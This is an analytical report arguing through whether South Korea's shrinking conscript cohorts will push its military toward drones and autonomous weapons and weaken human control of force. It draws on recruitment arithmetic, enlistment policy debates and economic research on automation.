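# Aging societies, shrinking conscript pools, and autonomous military systems

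## What the claim is and the terms it uses

Birth rates have fallen in Japan, South Korea, China, Russia and most of Europe, so the armed forces there have fewer young people to recruit. Many of these governments expect drones, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) to do some of the work that soldiers would otherwise have done.

South Korea has an unusually explicit plan of this kind. At April 2026 birth rates, a South Korean woman would have 0.93 children over her life, according to Yi's *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026). The country had 450,000 troops in 2025, about 50,000 too few to maintain its defences (Reuters, *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*, 2025). The defence ministry aims to cut conscripts from 60 to 37 percent of active personnel by 2040, with officers and sergeants making up the rest (Herald Business,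 *Service terms of four to five years under review*). By the same year it wants about thirty times its present strength in drones and other uncrewed systems, according to Yang's *Reservists Are Already Undergoing Drone Warfare Training*. The army rehearsed the idea on 14 October 2026 by sending drones and uncrewed vehicles into dangerous ground ahead of soldiers (The Straits Times, *Robots first, soldiers follow*, 2026).

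Some writers expect such plans to change politics as well as armies. They argue that a state that fights with machines needs its citizens less and so has less reason to listen to them. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) makes this case for robotic warfare in general. Adding the demographic story at the start and worries about autonomous weapons at the end produces a longer argument with six premises.

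### The six premises

1. Cohorts are shrinking. A cohort is everyone born in the same year.
2. Other ways of finding soldiers fall short. Governments can lengthen service, call up women, raise pay, recruit immigrants or rely more on reservists, and all of this together does not close the gap.
3. States buy machines instead. This is substitution: using machines for work that soldiers or workers did before.
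4. Remote control still uses people, so armies make the machines autonomous. They hand software more and more of the work, and eventually the choice of target.
5. State power then depends less on the population, and citizens lose leverage. Leverage is the influence citizens have over a government because it needs something they can withhold. Decoupling is the weakening of the link between the size or consent of a population and the power of its state.
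6. Governments become less willing to keep humans in control of weapons. Every human check costs an army people it lacks, and citizens without leverage cannot insist on the check.

Any one of these six premises can be false while the other five are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all six together about a 26 percent chance (0.8 to the sixth power).

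| Premise | How it could fail alone | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shrinking cohorts | Births recover, though too late to help an army for some two decades | Birth records and population projections |
| 2. No other source of soldiers | Better pay, longer terms or the conscription of women fill the ranks | Recruitment results in South Korea, Japan and Europe |
| 3. Machines instead | Armies simply shrink, or buy machines for reasons unrelated to manpower | Comparisons between countries, including China, which has people in abundance |
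| 4. From remote control to autonomy | One person learns to direct many machines and still chooses every target | Crew sizes, supervision experiments, the war in Ukraine |
| 5. Lost leverage | The state still needs workers, taxpayers and obedient officials | The history of conscription and voting rights; research on protest, taxation and casualties |
| 6. Weaker human control | Governments short of soldiers support strict rules anyway | States' votes and statements on autonomous weapons |

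Both premises about machines are causal claims, and both have serious rival explanations. Armies may buy drones because drones are cheap. Yang puts an Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone at about $20,000 and the American Patriot missile that might shoot it down at about $4 million, a difference that would also matter to an army with plenty of recruits. If a shortage of people does drive adoption, Severini suggests, a state short of people should accept even robots that fight worse than soldiers, because they spare workers and conscripts, while a state with many men and little access to advanced electronics may do without them. If armies with plentiful recruits buy machines just as eagerly, a shortage of recruits explains little of the demand.

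Radio jamming gives armies a reason to adopt autonomous weapons that is separate from any shortage of recruits. Most remotely controlled machines need an unbroken wireless link, and jamming is now widespread on the battlefield. Severini notes that both Russia and Ukraine have turned to drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot cut off but which limits range and movement. Software that finds the target without any link avoids jamming without needing a cable, so even an army with more than enough operators would want it. The spread of autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence that demography drives their adoption, unless the effect of jamming can be separated out.

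The later premises also depend on each other less than their numbering suggests. Severini argues partly that leverage moves from citizens to the companies that build and maintain the robots. Citizens can dodge the draft, desert or mutiny, and a robot army removes those options. The companies, however, can withdraw. Google, for example, left Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing drone video, in 2018 after its employees protested. On this account the state comes to depend on fewer people, with different interests, but never becomes independent of people altogether. The sixth premise does not necessarily depend on the fifth. A government that runs out of drone operators may loosen human control for that reason alone, even if its citizens are as powerful as ever. The conclusion about human control could therefore be right even if the claim about citizens is wrong.

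### Births, cohorts and troops

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding together one year's birth rates for women of each age, from roughly 15 to 49. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable without migration. It is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and because some girls die before they can have children. If the rate stayed at 1.05, each generation would be about half the size of the one before.

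The fertility rate does not directly measure the number of births, which also depends on how many women are of childbearing age. When small cohorts grow up and become parents, births can keep falling while the fertility rate rises. Children become possible recruits only eighteen to twenty years after birth, so the cohorts that will supply soldiers in the early 2040s have already been born.

The conscript pool is the number of people who reach service age in a given year and can legally be called up. Song (2026), in the opening part of the Korean series *The Military Is Changing*, explains that the official South Korean figure counts men aged 20 in that year and leaves out reservists. The army gets fewer soldiers than this figure because some of these men fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers.

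Troop strength is the number of people serving at one time. The pool is a yearly flow and troop strength is a stock, and the length of service connects them:

conscripts serving at one time ≈ conscripts taken in per year × length of service in years

An army that takes in 100,000 conscripts a year for 18 months has about 150,000 in uniform. If it shortens the term to 10 months, it has about 83,000, even if the birth rate stays the same. A government can therefore create a shortage of soldiers by shortening service, or hide one by extending it.

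Authorized strength is the number of soldiers the law or plan allows. An army that falls below it is short of people. If the government lowers the number, the army gets smaller but may still be as large as its commanders want. News reports often confuse shortages with these planned reductions. The military participation ratio, which historians use to compare societies, is the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. A country of 50 million with 500,000 soldiers has a ratio of 1 percent.

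How a small cohort hurts an army depends on how the army recruits. A conscript army compels people to serve, so the size of the pool limits it directly. A volunteer army hires them, so it has to compete with civilian employers, who are also short of young people. A mixed army usually conscripts most of its recruits for short terms and hires specialists for longer careers. South Korea's ministry plans a mixed army. Herald Business reports that the ministry intends to keep universal conscription while it reviews terms of four to five years for technical sergeants.

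The type of army also affects citizens' leverage. Conscripts can resist a war by refusing to appear, which forces the state to hunt them down or give way. Under a volunteer system, most citizens have no service to withhold. Severini himself dates the declining value of mass armies to nuclear weapons, computers and precision targeting, which came before today's robots. Some decoupling may therefore have happened already, for reasons unrelated to low birth rates, and anyone who attributes it to robots has to show what effect they have beyond these earlier changes.

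### Uncrewed, remotely operated and autonomous

An uncrewed system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or gun with no person aboard, such as the vehicles that led the South Korean exercise. The term covers both systems that a soldier controls remotely and systems that software controls.

A remotely operated system is one that a person steers and fires from a distance. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, is a large armed drone flown by a crew on the ground. The closing part of *The Military Is Changing* (Song, 2026) lists what the US Air Force counts as part of the Reaper system: a pilot who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, a second operator for sensors and weapons, a ground station, a satellite link and maintenance staff. Such systems keep people out of danger but do not necessarily need fewer of them. The operator ratio, the number of machines one person can supervise at once,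 measures an army's progress in reducing the number of people needed.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which entered service in the late 1980s, is an early example. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, in this case an enemy radar, and then crashes into it. Autonomy in this sense does not require modern AI. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the Harpy's tracking functions are simple and its behaviour predictable.

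Other writers reserve "autonomous" for more sophisticated systems. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) distinguishes automatic, automated and autonomous systems. Automatic systems respond mechanically to a trigger, as a tripwire bomb does, automated ones follow several pre-programmed steps, and autonomous ones pursue goals within limits that people set. Horowitz classifies machines by how they work, whereas this report classifies weapons by what people still have to do, because that bears on manpower and control. This definition may be too broad. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that a similar American definition has been criticized because it might include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

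Having no crew and needing no operator are separate properties. Some fully crewed warships carry a gun that finds and shoots incoming missiles by itself once a sailor switches it on. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by software is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks each target. The same is true of a drone whose software steers it the last few hundred metres to a tank after the radio link fails, because its operator chose the tank.

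The fourth premise is about crossing this line. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AI can reduce the need for people "even remotely", by directing tanks, planes or ships without human supervision. But an army can also need fewer operators if it automates flight and navigation while people still choose the targets. Evidence for the premise therefore has to concern targeting, and counts of drones bought or hours flown by software are not enough.

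### Human control in one drone attack

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol ten kilometres of road behind enemy lines and look for fuel trucks. Its software compares the camera picture with images of military trucks, and it mistakenly marks a milk tanker parked beside a farmhouse.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The drone sends a picture of the truck to an operator and keeps circling. She enlarges it, sees the dairy's name on the side and refuses. The drone would also have held fire if she had been away from the screen or the enemy had jammed the link, even if the truck had been carrying fuel. With this arrangement, the army loses some real targets and needs enough operators to look at every picture.

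With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the attack. The drone signals that it will strike the tanker in fifteen seconds, and it does so unless the operator presses a button to stop it. Because she needs to act only when something looks wrong, she may be supervising eleven other drones, which appeals to an army short of people. If the link fails, the drone either breaks off or attacks with nobody able to intervene, depending on a choice that engineers or commanders made beforehand. By the definition above, this drone is an autonomous weapon even while the link works, because it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

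Weapons do not always stay in one of these arrangements. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a loitering munition that switches between attacks a human authorizes and attacks the AI carries out, depending on the mission. They would rather have regulators judge systems by their behaviour, and they propose extra oversight for any system that cannot work without machine learning and that helps to choose targets or advises on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. This would cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, which can escape extra oversight when it is classed as "human in the loop".

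Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand, direct and answer for each use of force, though its details are disputed. It concerns the quality of human involvement. Suppose the operator who must approve every attack receives forty requests an hour, with one blurred still for each, and her superior complains when she refuses. Suppose too that nobody has told her the software learned to recognise vehicles in forests and now flies over desert, a mismatch that Simmons-Edler and colleagues give as an example of how targeting models fail. If she approves the attack on the milk tanker along with every other request, there is a human in the loop, but hardly anyone would call her control meaningful.

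The opposite case is harder. A commander who knows the software's weaknesses sends the drone to attack only fuel trucks, for twenty minutes, over a stretch of road that civilians have left, and accepts responsibility for the result. Nobody approves the individual strikes. Whether he has met the standard depends on what counts as one "use of force". He has met it if the term means the whole mission, which he understood, directed and will answer for, but not if it means each strike, because he never knew which vehicle the drone would hit. Simmons-Edler and colleagues connect the principle with humanitarian campaigners who want a ban or a strict requirement for a human in the loop, and who would judge each strike separately. According to Song, the American rule requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, but not that a person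 approve every attack.

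## How falling births become a shortage of soldiers

A country's yearly intake of conscripts is the number of men in the cohort times the share who serve, so the number in uniform at one time depends on three things:

conscripts in uniform ≈ men in one yearly cohort × share who serve × years of service

The number of conscripts in service at any time depends on how many people reach conscription age, what share of them serve, and how long they serve. Only the first depends on births. The government sets the length of service and largely decides the share who serve through medical standards and exemptions.

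South Korea's defence ministry counts the men aged 20 each year and projects future numbers. Song gives the ministry's figures for 2019, 2022, 2035 and 2043, and *They say the selective volunteer system is not a 'volunteer military'* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives 224,127 men for 2025. About 80 percent of the men examined go into active service, according to *'Fundamental' overhaul of military service system vital for nat'l security* (The Korea Times, 2026), an interview with Hong So-young, who heads the agency that runs the draft. If that share stays the same and everyone serves the army's 18 months, yearly cohorts of the size projected for 2043 would keep 120,000 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 144,000 conscripts in service at a time.

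| Year | Men aged 20 | Conscripts in uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 | 398,000 |
| 2022 | 257,000 | 308,000 |
| 2025 | 224,000 | 269,000 |
| 2035 | 228,000 | 274,000 |
| 2043 | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The formula's result for 2025 closely matches the actual number of conscripts. South Korea had 450,000 troops that year, about 60 percent of them conscripts, or about 270,000. The match is partly luck, because sailors and airmen serve a few months longer and many men enlist before or after they turn 20. The ministry's forecast is a little higher than the formula's. Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, expected about 160,000 conscripts from the boys born in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). The formula gives that number if nine men in ten serve.

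The cohort hardly changes between 2025 and 2035, then almost halves over the next eight years. According to *Should women serve?* (Park, 2026), Hong told a parliamentary audit in October 2026 that the steep drop would come after 2037. South Korea is already short of troops, and it has about a decade of fairly steady cohorts in which to prepare for a much larger shortage.

### Why the next twenty years are already fixed

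South Korean women had 236,000 babies in 2023, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, and about 118,000 of them were boys. Those boys will turn 20 in 2043, and only immigration can add to their number. Kim and Kang count 129,588 newborn boys in 2025, a tenth more than in 2023, but they will not turn 20 until 2045. They would then supply about 155,000 conscripts, still far below the present number.

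South Korea's total fertility rate fell from 6.1 in 1960 to about 1.6 in 1990 (Lee and Botto, 2021, *Demographics and the Future of South Korea*), and it has been below 2.1 since 1984. At 1.6 children per woman, a generation is about three-quarters the size of its parents' generation. At 0.72, the low South Korea reached in 2023, it is about a third. If one generation has children at the first rate and the next at the second, the grandchildren's generation is about a quarter the size of their grandparents'. Hong called the shrinking conscript pool "a completely predetermined future" and said the country had made no comprehensive response to it.

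### Other ways to find soldiers

The government can still change the share of people who serve, the length of service, and the rule that only men are drafted. The second premise of the argument is that such changes cannot close the gap. Measured against the 2025 force of 269,000 conscripts, the 2043 cohort would fall 125,000 short. This comparison overstates the need, because the ministry plans to rely on fewer conscripts.

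The 2043 cohort would send 96,000 men a year into the South Korean military, so each extra month of service would add 8,000 soldiers. Conscripts would have to serve about 34 months to keep the force at its 2025 size. That is possible, since South Korean army conscripts served 33 to 36 months in the 1970s. Other countries have also lengthened service. France went from two years to three in 1913, partly because Germany had many more young men, and French socialists bitterly opposed the law. Taiwan extended its term from four months to a year in 2024. In South Korea, however, political pressure favors shorter service. Experts who worked on Lee Jae Myung's 2022 presidential campaign considered cutting the term to 12 months. Kim and Kang report an estimate that this would leave 330,000 active troops in 2040, compared with 380,000 under an 18-month term.

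**Lower medical standards and fewer exemptions.** If nine men in ten served instead of eight, the 2043 force would gain 18,000 conscripts. The extra men would come mostly from the roughly 10 percent whom the state now assigns to "supplemental" service because of lower fitness grades or other considerations. Hong said the government was deciding whether to scale that service back or abolish it, and might let these men apply for posts that let soldiers commute from home. The public institutions and designated industries where they now work would lose their labor.

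Exemptions for athletes and artists attract more attention but hardly affect the number of conscripts, since only about 220 people received them between 2008 and 2018. The draft agency plans to phase them out, according to Bahk's *Korea plans to phase out military service exemptions for athletes, artists* (2026). Meanwhile the government is widening another exception. From 2027 some AI researchers can meet their obligation by working in large companies' laboratories, with 240 places for researchers with master's degrees in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea reopens military service alternative for AI talent* (2026). The army is therefore competing with industry for the people it wants to run its new machines.

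**Conscripting women** is the only single change, apart from a service term of nearly three years, that would close the gap. Drafting women on the same terms as men would nearly double the pool and bring the 2043 force to about 280,000 conscripts, more than in 2025. Drafting only three women in ten would add about 50,000. Norway has conscripted women on the same terms as men since 2015, although it calls up only a small part of each cohort.

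Polls suggest that drafting women is less unpopular than politicians have assumed. *6 in 10 Koreans back mandatory military service for women* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that 59.6 percent of South Koreans supported it in August 2026 and 34 percent opposed it. Support was 64.8 percent among men and 54.5 percent among women. These results call for some caution because only 2.3 percent of the people contacted answered, and most respondents were too old to be drafted. The pollster was also a think tank affiliated with the Reform Party, one of whose lawmakers, Chun Ha-ram, has called for "gender-equal conscription".

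Lawmakers from two opposition parties raised the idea of conscripting women at the October audit, but Hong replied that neither her agency nor the ministry was officially considering it. Park describes documented sexual abuse in the armed forces and deep divisions between men and women over the issue. In *South Korea's female conscription debate tests the military's ability to adapt*, Ryu (2026) adds practical obstacles, including too few officers, unsuitable facilities and weak protection for victims. Money and time could fix the first two. Women can already volunteer as officers or sergeants, and their share of the force has risen from 6 to 9 percent in recent years, according to Stratfor.

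South Korea could recruit foreigners, as France has for its Foreign Legion since 1831. Hiring 10,000 a year on three-year contracts would eventually add 30,000 soldiers. The country could draw on a foreign population that grew from under 180,000 in 1995 to over 2.5 million in 2019, according to an essay in Lee and Botto's collection. But it would have to trust these recruits with weapons on its border with North Korea, and would probably have to offer them citizenship in return. So far the government has only commissioned a study of the conscription exemptions for naturalised citizens and North Korean defectors, and Hong described that study as an early step.

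**Older soldiers and reservists.** A sergeant who stays for twenty years does the work of five who each leave after four, so keeping soldiers can matter more than recruiting them. From 2028 any army sergeant who wants long-term service will be able to have it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Army NCOs Can Choose Long-Term Service if Desired*. Reservists add much less in peacetime. The number of short-term reservists rose from 79 in 2014 to 3,804 in 2022, according to CNA, an American research organisation. If each served 30 days a year, they would do the work of about 310 full-time soldiers. In September 2026 the army made 239 former conscripts reserve sergeants who would lead troops in a war (Lee Jong-yoon, 2026, *Army appoints 239 reserve sergeants*). The reserve will also shrink, because it consists largely of former conscripts.

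The ministry wants 50,000 technical sergeants and expects to pay staff sergeants about 40 million won ($27,000) a year. Paying all 50,000 that much would cost 2 trillion won (about $1.35 billion) a year. Kim Jong-dae, a former lawmaker whom Kim and Kang quote, says Taiwan could fill its volunteer force only after it raised pay to twice the starting salary of university graduates. Raising conscripts' pay can make recruiting sergeants harder because it reduces the extra pay for signing up for years. As a candidate in 2021, Lee promised to raise conscripts' pay above 2 million won a month by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung*. A new sergeant earned about 2.8 million won a month in 2026.

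### Ten months or thirty-six

Lee, who became president in June 2025, proposes to combine shorter conscription with better-paid volunteers. He first suggested this "selective enlistment" in 2016, when he was mayor of Seongnam, and repeated it to marines on the frontline island of Yeonpyeong in June 2026. Under the plan Yi describes, a man would serve either 10 months as a private or 36 months as a sergeant with better pay and benefits than sergeants now receive. Conscription would remain, and nobody could avoid service by declining both options. Lee argued that people do better work in roles that suit them and that the plan would give soldiers skills they could use in civilian jobs.

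The proposal would produce fewer soldiers than the present system unless enough men chose the longer track. If *p* is the share who choose 36 months, the average term has to equal today's 18:

36*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 18, so *p* = 8/26, or about 31 percent

In 2043, 31 percent would be about 29,500 men a year. The army commissioned only 1,470 sergeants in 2025, while 4,917 left, according to Kim and Kang. If just 10 percent chose the longer track, the 2043 force would have about 101,000 conscripts and short-term sergeants, compared with 144,000 under present rules. The break-even share is probably higher than 31 percent, because some of the new sergeants who now commit to four years would take the three-year option instead. But a headcount undervalues third-year sergeants, who know far more than privates who leave after ten months.

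The ministry's version, with its longer terms for technical sergeants, carries less risk because everyone else would still serve 18 months, so every volunteer would add to the force. If 10 percent of the 2043 cohort signed up for four years, the total would rise from 144,000 to 168,000. Ministry officials told Kim and Kang that they were not considering a shorter conscript term, which they feared would draw men away from the sergeants' track.

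Lee seems to have moved towards the ministry's position. By August 2026 the choice was between serving 18 to 21 months and serving four or five years (Yi, 2026, *Lee pushes for 'selective enlistment' to build smart, strong armed forces*), although Park still gave the shorter terms in October. Lee repeated the principle in a speech on 1 October but did not say how long either track would last (Moon, 2026, *Lee: selective enlistment will shift the force towards officers and sergeants*). His office has said that the scheme will start in 2027 and that the ministry will announce the details by the end of 2026 (The Asia Business Daily, *Blue House*). The new defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, is now responsible for the work. He made his first major change of generals in December (Hwang, 2026, *Six new four-star generals*).

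Military experts doubt that enough men would volunteer. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network, a civilian defence group, told Yi that few people apply even for short terms as sergeants, because many would rather start a civilian career than give up their freedom for a junior sergeant's pay. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, thought the military would still struggle to keep up troop numbers under a recruitment-based system. In the August poll, 47.4 percent supported selective enlistment and 41.9 percent opposed it, but about 41 percent of adults under 40 strongly opposed it.

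Another objection concerns fairness. Yoo Seung-min, a former lawmaker, argued that poverty would push young men into the long track, making them volunteers in name only. Jeong Han-beom of the Korea National Defense University answered that the state would offer young people technical training and a career. Both could be right. Seo Bok-kyung, a political scientist, worried that the technical posts would favour applicants who had studied computing and shut out many school leavers. If so, the poorest men might not be able to choose the long track at all.

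### Too few people or too few volunteers

South Korea is short of sergeants as well as conscripts, but the falling number of young men can explain only part of the sergeant shortage. The army filled 95 percent of its sergeant vacancies in 2020 and 42 percent in 2024, while the number of 20-year-old men fell by about a third over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. Kim and Kang report complaints about poor treatment and postings far from large cities.

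Volunteer armies in countries with far more young people than South Korea have also fallen short of their targets. Germany suspended conscription in 2011 and aimed for 203,000 troops by 2025, but it had only 184,000 in May 2022. Japan's forces have missed their recruiting targets every year since 2013, which Stratfor attributes mainly to economics and a lack of willingness to serve. A volunteer army needs only a small part of each cohort, so in principle it can grow while the cohort shrinks. Stratfor's analysts doubt that South Korea would have faced a shortage by 2035 if it had built an attractive professional army earlier. That may be too optimistic for a country with a large hostile army on its border, but the current plan does depend on making professional service attractive.

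An advisory committee to the ministry recommended keeping 350,000 active troops. If conscripts made up 37 percent of them, as the ministry intends for 2040, the army would need about 130,000 conscripts. The 2043 cohort would supply 144,000 men, some of whom would become officers or sergeants instead, so the conscript target is tight but plausible. Most of the difficulty is in persuading enough people to make a career of the army, which would need about 220,000 officers and sergeants, some 40,000 more than it has now, from a cohort about half the size of today's.

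Past armies took a much larger share of smaller populations. In 1960 South Korea had about 600,000 troops and a population of 25 million, a military participation ratio of 2.4 percent. In 2025 the ratio was about 0.9 percent. At the 1960 ratio, the country would have had more than 1.2 million soldiers. France had unusually low birth rates long before 1914 and still mobilised about eight million men during the First World War, roughly a fifth of its population. Both governments kept men in uniform for longer, and France was fighting for survival. They also had far fewer old people to support. By 2050 only about half of South Koreans are expected to be of working age, according to the essays that Lee and Botto collected, so every extra month of service would take workers from an economy already short of them.

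The second premise is therefore arithmetically wrong, since South Korea could keep as many conscripts in 2043 as it had in 2025 by drafting women or returning to the service terms of the 1970s. The premise is much stronger as a prediction of what a democracy will do in peacetime, because the measures that governments readily adopt add thousands of soldiers, and no government supports the ones that would add a hundred thousand. An attack from the North, or a few more years of polls like the one in August, could change that faster than any rise in births.

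## Does a shortage of people lead armies to buy machines?

A government that will neither draft women nor keep men in uniform for three years can accept a smaller army or give some of its soldiers' work to machines. According to the third premise, it will buy the machines. This follows the economic reasoning that when something a producer needs becomes scarce, its price rises, and the producer uses less of it and more of whatever else can do the job.

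Until 1964, a government program let Mexican laborers (braceros) work temporarily on American farms. After the program ended, farms bought mechanical harvesters and switched to crops that machines could handle more easily, according to research that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo cite in *Demographics and Automation* (2021). An army short of soldiers could similarly send machines to do a job or give up jobs that machines do badly.

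### Aging and industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo asked whether aging pushes whole economies towards automation. In their model, workers aged 21 to 55, whom they call middle-aged, do the physical work of production. Older workers do support jobs, and machines can do some of the production tasks. A firm gives such a task to a machine when

*W* / *A* > *P*

where *W* is the wage of a middle-aged worker, *A* is the number of machines it takes to match one worker, and *P* is the cost of renting a machine. Suppose a welder does as much as two robots, and each robot costs $25,000 a year. The firm keeps the welder while her wage is below $50,000 and replaces her once it is higher. Aging leaves fewer people for production work, which raises their wage and pushes more tasks past this point. Higher wages also make new machines more profitable to invent, so companies develop more of them.

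To test the model, they compared robot purchases in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55. The later years were forecasts, which made sense because a robot lasts about 12 years and buyers have to plan ahead. The number of robots per thousand industrial workers rose from 0.87 to 5.05 in the faster-aging half of the countries and from 0.40 to 1.90 in the slower-aging half.

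Aging alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in how fast they added robots. The ratio of older to middle-aged people was rising by roughly 0.2 more in Germany than in the United States. A difference of that size adds an estimated 0.15 robots per thousand workers each year, or about three over the whole period, half of the gap between the two countries. When countries with large manufacturing sectors were given more weight, aging explained about 80 percent of the gap. The higher figure appears in *Study*, MIT News' summary for general readers.

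The correlation could also arise if robots changed the population, for example by driving young workers abroad. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, when firms had few robots to buy, and the estimated effect became slightly larger. Aging before 1990 did not predict robot purchases after 1993. Aging also did not predict imports of computers or manual machine tools, which do not replace production workers in the same way. These results are strong evidence that aging caused some of the automation. The comparison excludes Japan and Russia, however, because statisticians changed how they counted robots there.

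The American evidence is weaker. The two economists had no count of robots for each area, so they looked for integrators, companies that install and maintain robots, in 722 commuting zones (local labor markets). Where aging was 10 percentage points greater, a zone was about 6.5 points more likely to have an integrator, compared with an average chance of 20 percent. That estimate again relies on past birth rates, because workers move to places with jobs. A plain comparison of zones gives a difference of only about 1.5 points.

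A shortage of middle-aged workers seems to explain the effect. In American data, the share of people in blue-collar jobs drops sharply after the age of 50 or 55, and robots reduced jobs and wages mostly for people between 35 and 54. The effect of aging was also greatest in industries that employ few older workers. A ten-point increase in aging added 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, but only 0.05 in textiles. After Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for age mix, growth or decline in the total population made no difference.

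Aging could also favor machines by making them cheaper to finance. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which people who expect to live longer save more for retirement, which lowers interest rates. But AI arrives independently of aging in this model, so the model cannot show that aging causes firms to adopt it. Better AI also raises wages in the model, unless it replaces workers much more easily than most estimates suggest. Higher civilian wages would make it harder for armies to recruit young people.

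### How conscription hides the cost of a soldier

A shortage of workers raises a factory's wage bill, but a shortage of conscripts may not raise a defence ministry's, because the ministry sets their pay by decree. Suppose a young man could earn 30 million won a year in a civilian job and the ministry pays him 18 million. He bears the 12 million difference himself, as a tax paid in work. Across South Korea's 269,000 conscripts, that gap would total 3.2 trillion won a year, none of which would appear in the defence budget.

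If a machine could do the conscript's job for 22 million won a year, the country would gain by buying it, since his civilian work is worth 30 million. But the ministry pays only 18 million for him, so it would lose 4 million by switching and keeps him instead. If young men become scarcer and civilian employers offer 36 million, the ministry still pays 18 million and still has no financial reason to buy the machine.

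The ministry notices the shortage when posts stay empty. It then compares the machine with an unfilled post, and 22 million won may look cheap. A conscript army will therefore probably buy few machines for years and then many at once, while a volunteer army, which has to match rising wages, will probably start earlier. Raising conscripts' pay would also bring the purchase forward. If they earned 24 million won a year, roughly what Lee promised in 2021, the ministry would save money by buying the machine before any post fell empty. It could also avoid the choice by lowering the army's authorized strength so that no posts are officially vacant.

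Comparing conscript armies with volunteer armies is a weak test of whether a shortage of people leads armies to buy machines, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the data behind *Markets and Manpower*, which cover 99 countries over 40 years, states were more likely to use conscripts if they faced greater threats or regulated their labor markets more heavily. If a conscript army has many drones, the reason might therefore be the threats its country faces rather than its supply of recruits.

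Soldiers also differ in age and work from the people whom industrial robots replaced. Most conscripts are about 20, whereas robots mainly displaced workers aged 35 to 54. A welding robot repeats one movement in a building designed around it, while a patrol has to cross ground that an enemy is trying to make impassable. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that aging led to fewer new robots in industries where machines could do less of the work, and agriculture was among the least suitable. By that logic, armies short of soldiers would be expected to buy machines for guarding fences and moving supplies long before they buy machines for clearing houses.

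Armies may be more sensitive than factories to falling births in one respect. A country with half as many people needs roughly half as many cars, so its car plants need fewer workers, but its land border is as long as before and the army on the other side has not shrunk. A falling total population might therefore push an army towards machines even though it had no such effect on industry. Armies also know years in advance that a cohort will shrink. Firms responded as strongly to expected aging as to aging that had already happened, and a defense ministry that buys machines in 2026 because cohorts will collapse after 2037 would be doing the same.

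### Rich countries with few people

Horowitz applied the economic argument to armies in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He expected the greatest interest in military AI from wealthy countries that have expensive labor or small populations and struggle to recruit, such as Australia, Canada and many European states. He quoted an Australian general, Mick Ryan, who argued that AI and robotics together could make up for a small population.

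Horowitz also named Israel as a country with more capital than labor. But Israeli women have about three children each, more than women in any other rich country. Israel's example supports the idea that a small, rich country under threat will buy machines, but not the idea that falling births are the reason. A small population and an aging one can both leave an army short of people, but only aging makes the shortage worse each year.

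He thought that democracies and autocracies would want the technology for different reasons. Elected governments can use it to reduce the burden of war on the population and the danger to their soldiers. Autocrats, who do not trust their people, can use it to rely on fewer of them. Neither motive depends on the birth rate. An elected government would want to protect its soldiers even if it had twice as many, and a dictator who fears his own conscripts may fear them more when there are more of them.

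Even an army that needs machines may not buy them. Horowitz pointed out that fighter pilots dominate the US Air Force, which was slow to invest in drones. He also blamed bureaucratic resistance for the failure to fund the X-47B, an American drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. An army that automates too late may not learn of its mistake until a war starts, whereas a company would lose customers within a few years.

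### What predicts drones, robots and tanks

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones. They found that countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix features of the two. Technological capacity strongly predicted whether a country would get the most sophisticated models. The paper's abstract mentions neither birth rates nor recruitment.

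In *Determinants of Military Robotics Proliferation* (2018), a Czech team, Olejníček, Odehnal and colleagues, studied military robots of all kinds. They collected 19 figures for each of 78 countries in 2015 and used a computer to sort the countries into three groups with similar figures. One group consisted of 17 rich, stable countries where an hour of work cost $37 on average, compared with $6 and $9 in the other two. Robots made up about two and a half times as large a share of weapons in this group as in the others.

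The economic argument predicts that pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. The countries with expensive labor also had the most advanced companies, the most industrial robots and the most soldiers abroad, and sorting countries by similarity cannot separate the effects of these differences. The 19 figures do not include population, age or births, although the team mentions earlier work that listed armies' growing personnel gap as a cause of robot purchases. Some of the countries the team expected to acquire more military robots, such as Nigeria, Ethiopia and Uganda, have very young populations.

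Tanks provide an older test, since they also let an army rely more on equipment. Sechser and Saunders (2010), in *The Army You Have*, studied how heavily armies relied on armored vehicles between 1979 and 2001. In *The new defense budget may change less than you think* (2014), they reported that countries that had recently failed to defeat insurgents on their own soil had fewer armored vehicles per soldier, presumably because fighting insurgents takes people. Countries that had failed in such a war abroad had slightly more. Neither this summary nor the abstract of *Droning On* mentions birth rates.

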